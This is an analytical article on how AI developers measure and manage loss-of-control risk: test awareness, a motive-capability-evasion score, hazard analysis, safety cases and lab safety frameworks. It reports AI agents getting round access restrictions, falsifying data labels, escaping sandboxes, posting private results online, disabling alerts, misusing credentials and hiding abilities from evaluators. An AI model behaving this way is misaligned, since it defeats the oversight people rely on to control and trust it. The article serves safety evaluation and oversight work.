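Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's other tests. In simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, it caused a bad outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. When an access restriction or content policy blocked it, Astra looked for a way round in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol. AISI also found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research in a simulated company. Any one of these results would be misleading on its own.

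### How often newer models recognise tests

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, by saying so or refusing to answer, much more often than earlier models. *Section 4a* reports that evaluation awareness in the audit of Mythos Preview was about 30% higher than for Claude Opus 4.6.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are higher, though they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the companies' tests and definitions differ. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra in six staged environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

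One of Apollo's environments gave the model a research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), a rate about 200 times lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

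GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness less often when OpenAI replayed its employees' real coding tasks with simulated tools, a form of the deployment simulation described earlier. It did so in 9.6% of those tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in the year, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the newer model's system card.

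All of these figures depend on what the models wrote or did, and Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI asked models to change how they reasoned, GPT-5.5 did so in only 1.7% of cases with medium-length reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Transformer notes that Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the recorded one. thezvi expects future Astra models to always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't establish that, but a low recorded rate wouldn't rule it out.

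### A combined score for loss of control

Each of these tests covers one kind of misbehaviour. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine many kinds into a single forecast. They borrow from theories of why people commit crimes and argue that an AI system can escape control only if it has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring.

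They divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking skill and deception, and measure them with 29 tasks. Each task gives a score from 0 to 1. They average the scores within each aspect, average the aspects within each factor, and multiply:

*loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion*

Multiplying scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would give a model an overall score of 0.096. If any of the three is zero, so is the overall score, which reflects the idea that a model needs all three. The overall score is not a probability. The 13 models that Huang and colleagues tested got between 0.06 and 0.17, and the most capable models didn't always score highest.

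To check whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 versions of each, 400 cases in all. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, didn't detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. When they also looked at individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

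With only 13 models, the higher figure is uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Even this range assumes the models are independent, but five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. All the models were several releases old when the study came out.

Some of the scenarios also pushed the models towards the harm. In one published example, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of malicious software. An agent that complies is following a bad instruction, which is closer to misuse than to an accident.

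A model's awareness of being tested can distort results in a less visible way, by lowering its score for hiding abilities. On average, the models scored 0.71 out of 1 on recognising monitoring and their stage of development, but only 0.18 on hiding their abilities and 0.21 on sabotaging the monitor. Huang and colleagues conclude that recognising oversight doesn't necessarily lead a model to evade it, and they cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 as highly aware but reluctant to act on it. But their test for hidden abilities compares a model's answers when a prompt describes an evaluation with its answers when the prompt describes real use. A model that recognised both prompts as tests would give the same answers each time and get a low score.

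A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would do well in both the 29 tasks and the 400 cases, so the check against simulated failures can't detect this. The correlation would look strong even though the score would not predict how the model behaves elsewhere.

The framework is more convincing as a way of finding a model's weak points. Huang and colleagues retrained one Qwen model on only the three kinds of bad motive where it scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. Training on all five kinds lowered the rate by the same amount but harmed general ability more. When they also told the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at, the rate fell to 22%.

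### What testers can do about awareness

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, it mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring roughly as often in the replays as in real use. But Astra mentioned tests more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same tasks, so one model may recognise a simulation that another can barely distinguish from real use.

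A model can also learn a lot from small clues. AISI reported that the agent that identified the institute from inside an isolated test environment also pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testing on live systems would be even more realistic, but risky. In August, AISI disclosed an incident in which its agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access beforehand. Replaying records of real work is safer, but those records won't contain many of the rare opportunities for misbehaviour that staged scenarios are designed to test.

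Another remedy is to measure test awareness and correct for it. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test awareness that the models put in writing doesn't explain the improvement. This correction can't remove cases where a model recognised the replay but didn't mention it.

OpenAI also uses a monitor to look for "oversight gaming", in which a model's reasoning about how it will be graded seems to lead to the behaviour testers observe. OpenAI acknowledges that a finding of oversight gaming is an interpretation of the written reasoning and doesn't prove what caused the behaviour. It suggests treating tests in which the model reasons a lot about grading much like tests whose questions the model has seen in training.

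Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that corresponded to ideas like fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. It then weakened these patterns while the model took the tests. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even so, it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement over them, Transformer reports.

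This is the best evidence that awareness changes behaviour, because the researchers altered the awareness and saw what happened. It also helps testers estimate how much to discount a good result. But researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, and the model may recognise tests in other ways. Suppression may also make the model less able to notice suspicious content. If the model then misbehaves because it missed a genuine warning sign, testers would overestimate the effect of awareness.

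Outside testers often can't try any of this. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's. More time and access to the model's internal activity would let outsiders repeat the developer's checks and look for patterns it had missed. That would make the results more trustworthy, but outsiders would still face the same scientific problem as the developer. Reading a model's reasoning is also less useful when there is less of it. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra carried out successful simulated attacks without writing any reasoning.

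### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, argues that researchers were reading too much into staged scenarios. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach sign language to apes, in which some researchers relied on striking anecdotes, described the animals in human terms and failed to rule out simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the work on scheming. Testers might tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then give it an obvious chance to deceive someone. If it does so, it may be following instructions or playing along with a story.

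Later tests answer part of this objection by using controlled experiments with counts, so nobody has to interpret a single alarming transcript. AISI ran its scenario hundreds of times, compared several models and varied the instructions. Apollo added a control version of its welfare task in which the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra then produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo would have expected 34 at the earlier rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

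The scenarios are also harder to dismiss as contrived because similar things have happened outside them. AISI modelled its test on real attacks, and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

But the objection about simpler explanations still has force. The drop from 60 attacks to 2 suggests that Astra attacked mostly because its instructions left room for it, not because it was determined to. OpenAI similarly says its coding agents misbehave mainly because they are too eager to finish and assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Calling this scheming would over-read the evidence, but it is still an accident risk, because an attack harms the system's owner just as much whether the agent was scheming or overeager. The objection applies most strongly to the scenarios from Huang and colleagues in which the instructions ask for the bad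 behaviour.

People can also read too much into reassuring results. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post about the system card, argues that Astra could have passed many of OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to be aligned. That is true, but no clean result could rule out pretence, and the possibility isn't evidence that Astra was pretending. AISI's simulation gives better grounds for caution, because Astra did carry out a kind of forbidden attack in it.

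AISI thinks it can greatly expand its method of building tests from past incidents. These tests will mostly find failures like those seen in earlier models. AISI describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent, unsolved problem.

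## Hazard analysis and safety cases for a whole deployment

To find dangers that nobody has encountered yet, safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing study how people, software and procedures work together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents happen without any part failing. Parts that each work as intended can interact in ways their designers did not foresee.

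One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software did what its specification required. Separate tests of the legs and the software would not have revealed the problem.

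AI agents can cause the same kind of accident. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as also covering notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. A harmless instruction became dangerous because the agent interpreted it too broadly and was able to turn off the alerts.

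### An STPA of a coding agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas explain in a 2018 handbook, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a machine, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback about it. Analysts look for ways the instructions could be wrong, late or missing, even if every part is working.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company. They built the scenario from laws, published research and developers' public documents, and filled the gaps with assumptions. They assumed the company already monitored its agents, reviewed their code and restricted what some of them could run, and asked whether serious risks remained.

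They define loss of control in this setting as staff no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. For example, a company that needs a week to reverse a change has lost control if the change will cause serious harm within a day.

The analysis starts from the losses the company regards as unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They then identify eight hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the model can actually do.

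A safety constraint is the inverse of a hazard. Here, the constraint is that the safeguards must always be adequate for the model's actual abilities. If they aren't, a further constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either improve the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover. A capability test helps by measuring the model's abilities, but it doesn't measure the safeguards.

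The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers give the agent its tasks, and the agent changes the code. Instructions pass down this chain and feedback passes up. Each controller acts on its own understanding of what is happening below it, which may be wrong or out of date.

The analysts then ask how each instruction could be unsafe. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the safety team's order to stop an agent. Carlucci and colleagues discuss the example in which the order comes late, and the other examples are invented.

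| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The team thinks the agent is idle, so it lets a harmful run continue |
| Giving it causes harm | The team stops the agent halfway through moving a database, which leaves the records corrupted |
| It comes at the wrong time | The team stops the agent after it has already done the damage |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team lifts the stop before anyone has found the cause |

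The last step is to work out how each unsafe instruction could come about. Carlucci and colleagues give two scenarios for the late stop. The team may recognise the danger but lose time getting a decision through the company's procedures, or a warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team.

OpenAI's published target in August 2026 was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, the company expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after a concern surfaced, even if everyone met the targets.

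By November, OpenAI had a central control that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This is a useful improvement, but it shortens the hour only slightly if the delay comes before anyone gives the order.

### What model tests miss

Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to check whether a company's plan for controlling its models is complete on paper. AI companies don't publish such a plan in one place, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in it.

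The public record was fairly detailed about monitoring and code review, but much less detailed about who was responsible for what. It did not show who had the authority to pause or restrict a model, who assessed catastrophic risk or who reported incidents. It described the software that enforces access rules, but not who writes or updates those rules. It identified an official who could allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to narrow its use. The researchers point out that companies may have given people these jobs without saying so publicly.

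The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks at how ordinary work can lead to an accident when every control operates as designed. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify four patterns:

- Controls weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review process unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.
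- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's work becomes the standard for judging its later work. As it writes more of the code, tests and documentation, any bias it has may spread into the checks that should catch that bias.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

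A simple calculation shows how weaker controls could increase harm. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 changes a month, one in 1,000 would do harm, and reviewers miss 20% of the harmful ones. Two harmful changes get through each month. If the agent's output triples and the overstretched reviewers miss 40%, the number rises to 12. Each change the model proposes is no more likely to be harmful than before, so repeating the model's tests would show no difference.

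These findings are possibilities that Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm in any real company. FRAM requires analysts to observe how people actually work, but the team had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They used language models to help propose scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw up different lists. They dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

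FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is better suited to analyzing the agent that misunderstood the instruction about Slack than one that is trying to evade its monitors.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

A developer can reduce many of these dangers without first predicting what the model will do. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research suggest concentrating on factors outside the model, because researchers don't yet understand well how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They consider the deployment context, which is the task and the environment in which the system does it, and the system's affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, and permissions are the authorisations that govern how it uses them. An agent with an email account has the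 affordance of sending messages, but its permissions may require a person to approve each one.

If an AI company used an agent to repair one faulty program, Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the context is high-stakes. They count AI research and development as high-stakes, along with military uses and critical infrastructure, so even this routine job might qualify. Staff should then work out how a mistake could spread to connected systems.

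For each affordance, staff should ask whether the agent needs it and list everything the agent could do with it. This agent needs to read and run the program, but probably doesn't need the internet or the customer database. Under least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security, it should have only the permissions its task requires. For example, it might be allowed to edit one folder but have to ask before deleting anything. Stix and colleagues add that future systems may be able to persuade poorly informed staff to grant more access, so the people who approve requests need to understand what they are approving.

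This approach is especially useful for assessing accident risks before release because a developer can list an agent's permissions in advance, but can't list everything the model might do. The limits also work regardless of why the agent goes wrong, which matters because Stix and colleagues expect some malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment.

However, the limits depend on the software that enforces them. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get round the network barriers and gain limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident is an example of the hazard in the STPA, because a safeguard had not kept up with what the model could do.

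Limiting an agent's access also makes it less useful, and customers may remove the limits after release. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into riskier settings with broader access. They think society would then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Their argument is theoretical and they give no probability, but the commercial pressure it relies on is already easy to see. They want governments and companies to prepare emergency plans as well as restrict access.

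### The parts of a safety case

A safety case combines a list of hazards and access limits with test results in an argument for a particular decision. The list alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

A safety case needs a claim about what will not happen, a description of the setting in which the claim holds, evidence, and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The setting matters because a case for a coding agent with access to one folder does little to show that the same model is safe with access to the whole company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and counts training and adding safeguards as development.

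*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue from inability, meaning that the system can't cause a catastrophe; from control, meaning that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one; or from trustworthiness, meaning that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. Fourth, if AI systems become much more powerful than people, the developer might have to defer to AI advisers whose judgement it has found credible.

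A single case can combine these arguments. Suppose a company claims that for the next three months its coding agent will not cause serious harm through changes that staff fail to catch in time. An invented case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Kind of argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't put code into use without a review | Control | A red team tries to get round the access rules | Staff have granted exceptions since the test |
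| Reviewers catch harmful changes | Control | Staff plant known faults and count how many reviewers find | Reviewers trust the agent's explanation |
| The agent rarely proposes harmful changes | Trustworthiness | Propensity tests and replays of real tasks | The agent recognises the tests |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | Control | Timed drills | Real alerts wait in a queue |

The hazard analysis provides many of the claims and weaknesses, and the model tests provide some of the evidence. The company also has to explain how far the claims depend on one another. An occasional lapse by reviewers may be acceptable if the agent almost never proposes harmful code, but if the propensity tests are unreliable, the review has to be good enough to protect the company on its own.

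OpenAI has some evidence on how well test scores predict behavior in real use. It found that, contrary to its expectations, models that reason a lot about how testers will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. This supports using the tests to compare models, but it doesn't justify treating a model's failure rate on a test as its rate in real use.

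OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found agents using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. They suit this because an auditor can adapt its next attempt to what the model has just done, and staff can then check whether the safeguards would have caught the behaviour.

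### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required something much like a safety case. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, it called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that month and one on Mythos Preview in April.

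Carlucci and colleagues drew on both reports for their generic company. The Mythos Preview report describes two layers of automated monitoring, after which people read roughly 30 summaries a week. People review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. AI-assisted review mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers merge their own code into the main codebase less consistently. The company's security measures are intended to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not hostile states or sophisticated insiders.

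Anthropic also admits to gaps in its safeguards. It argues that its agents communicate with one another through text channels that it monitors, but concedes that "models will discover unmonitored channels". It says that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour, so a claim that they would catch a misaligned model rests for now on Anthropic's judgement. These disclosures let outsiders see which parts of the argument have no measurements behind them.

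### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI has moved towards making the case earlier, partly because its models did harm before any release. In July 2026, besides the attack on Hugging Face, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

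In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, generalised this precaution, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

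The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed safeguards. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and stop any run that passed set limits. They would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and attack their own containment systems to find gaps. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training would not teach it to hide its intentions there.

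The guidelines also fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public record. Several senior people, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety documentation, and any of them could veto the run. The run's managers would be accountable for the documentation in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This automatic pause addresses the late stop in the STPA, since it would not have to wait for a decision. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

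*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a process that also covers later stages. A model starts in research, moves to internal deployment, where staff use it for practical work, and may then go to customers. It has to pass a safety review before each move. The reviewers assess the model and its safeguards, and ask whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

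The balance of protections changes between training and internal use. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment and relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no live internet access. It has its strongest models try to break out of them. Staff who use a model internally may give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls on the wider system. A safety case would therefore rest less on control and more on trustworthiness, which is harder to support with tests.

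Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The veto in the September guidelines is stronger because any one reviewer could stop a training run.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model fell short in staying within the scope of its task and authorisation, and in how it described its work to users.

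These are failures of propensity. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. An agent has to persist past error messages to be useful, but one that never gives up may use somebody else's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) likewise reports that it had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

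The decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a model because of how it tends to behave, even when that is inconvenient. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. But the company was under unusual pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and its executives were about to meet President Trump. Outsiders can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release without this pressure.

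They also can't easily compare later models with the same standard, because Jain described it only as an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. The system cards OpenAI has since published for its GPT-6.2 models include tests of whether agents get round explicit refusals and whether they hide obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. These behaviours are close to the faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI published a pass mark for each test, it would be clear whether a new model had improved enough or the company had accepted more risk.

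### Hazards without probabilities

Hazard analysis identifies ways an accident could happen but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. A company that finds eight hazards can't tell from the list whether to fix them in a week, delay the release or cancel it. It also can't compare the remaining risk with the benefits.

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no probabilities and did not rank their findings. They thought that estimates based on public documents alone would look more precise than they were. For cyberattacks, analysts can divide an attack into standard steps and use decades of records to estimate the chance of success at each one, but for loss of control they have no agreed steps and no past catastrophes to count. Propensity tests are too immature to supply the missing numbers.

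That is a fair reason to leave the numbers out, and some findings are useful without them. If nobody has clear authority to restrict a model, a company can appoint someone at little cost, even if emergencies are rare. The objection is stronger when the remedy is expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A company deciding whether to double that spending on monitoring would want to know how many accidents it would prevent.

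Measurements from inside the company could provide part of the answer. In the example of the 10,000 code changes, the number of accidents depended on how much code the agent proposed, how often it was harmful and how much of the harmful code reviewers missed. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how much code agents produce per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. These figures would provide little information about unprecedented catastrophes, but they could show that ordinary accidents were becoming more likely before such an accident happened.

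### Who checks the case

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in concluding that the system is safe. It also chooses the evidence, and it may miss the same dangers it missed when building the system. An outsider who reads the finished document may check whether the argument is consistent instead of looking for what it leaves out, much like the code reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first.

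Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures about their safeguards and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some details would help an attacker. An outsider with access can disagree with a company on specific points, as METR did when it doubted part of Anthropic's August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

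Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most because seeing no attempts is weak evidence if staff would not have noticed them.

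Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

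## Why safety frameworks track misuse and autonomy

Before outsiders can check a developer's safety case, the developer has to decide which dangers need one, largely by choosing the categories in its safety framework. Most frameworks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy. Few include the mistakes an agent might make in ordinary work, although such mistakes already happen.

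### If a capability appears, a safeguard must follow

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and safeguard it against misuse before releasing it.

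The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this "if-then" structure. The forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without safeguards. Developers use the second to judge whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or train it further.

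The forum considers this structure especially useful for dangers that have not yet appeared. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help a novice build a weapon can still agree on what to do if a test shows that it can.

A developer's promise to restrict a model under a certain condition is useful only if the developer can tell, before any harm occurs, that the condition has been met. Capability tests often make that possible for misuse and autonomy. Accidents can be much harder to test for. For example, a developer could promise to restrict an agent that would destroy a customer's records more than once in ten million tasks, but showing that an agent stays below that rate would take tens of millions of test runs without a failure.

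Threat modelling, the usual way of looking for dangers, also favours misuse. The forum defines it as anticipating "how various threat actors might leverage frontier AI" to cause harm, and analysts who start with a threat actor will mostly find misuse. But the forum says they can also start with a model's capabilities and ask how the model might cause harm inadvertently.

OpenAI's framework covers accidents only after a model has crossed a threshold. The company then considers two ways the harm could happen: a malicious user could direct the model, or a misaligned model could act alone. To show that it has dealt with the misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model can't work autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would stop it, or that it lacks the necessary access.

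The framework covers an agent that breaks into another company without being asked, because a criminal might want an agent to do the same thing, but it has no threshold for an agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong files.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the if-then rule to Astra, which it thought might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The framework didn't yet specify safeguards for that level, and required the company to halt further development until it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept many Astra and cybersecurity research projects paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, although the recent attack on Hugging Face also gave OpenAI reason to be careful.

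The attack also exposed a weakness in the rule, because a developer that wrongly believes its model lacks a capability may leave out the safeguard that capability requires. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. According to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

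### From the first policies to the current lists

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic based its system of levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A model needed stronger protection if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself.

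OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. All three companies' first frameworks therefore covered both misuse and autonomy.

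The frameworks later became more specific about autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic made the automation of AI research a separate threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI split its autonomy category into three and kept only self-improvement on its main list. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment in February 2025 to cover models that might undermine human control. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

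By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows the categories for nine of them. Anthropic's row reflects the policy that took effect in February 2026, and the others follow METR's list.

| Developer | Misuse | Autonomy or loss of control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated research; sabotage by AI systems | None |
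| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Machine learning research; misalignment | None |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | None | None |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons | Loss of control | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
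| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks | Automated AI research | None |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation | None | Illegal discrimination; insecure code |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion and manipulation | No separate category | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

Of the twelve policies METR examined, eleven covered biological weapons, and eight covered automated AI research, autonomy, misalignment or loss of control. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation.

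Only Cohere and NVIDIA listed everyday harms such as insecure code or discrimination, and METR found no capability thresholds in either company's policy. This suggests that setting thresholds tends to narrow the range of risks a company lists. The sample is small, though, and Naver, a South Korean company that also has no thresholds, listed only misuse and loss of control.

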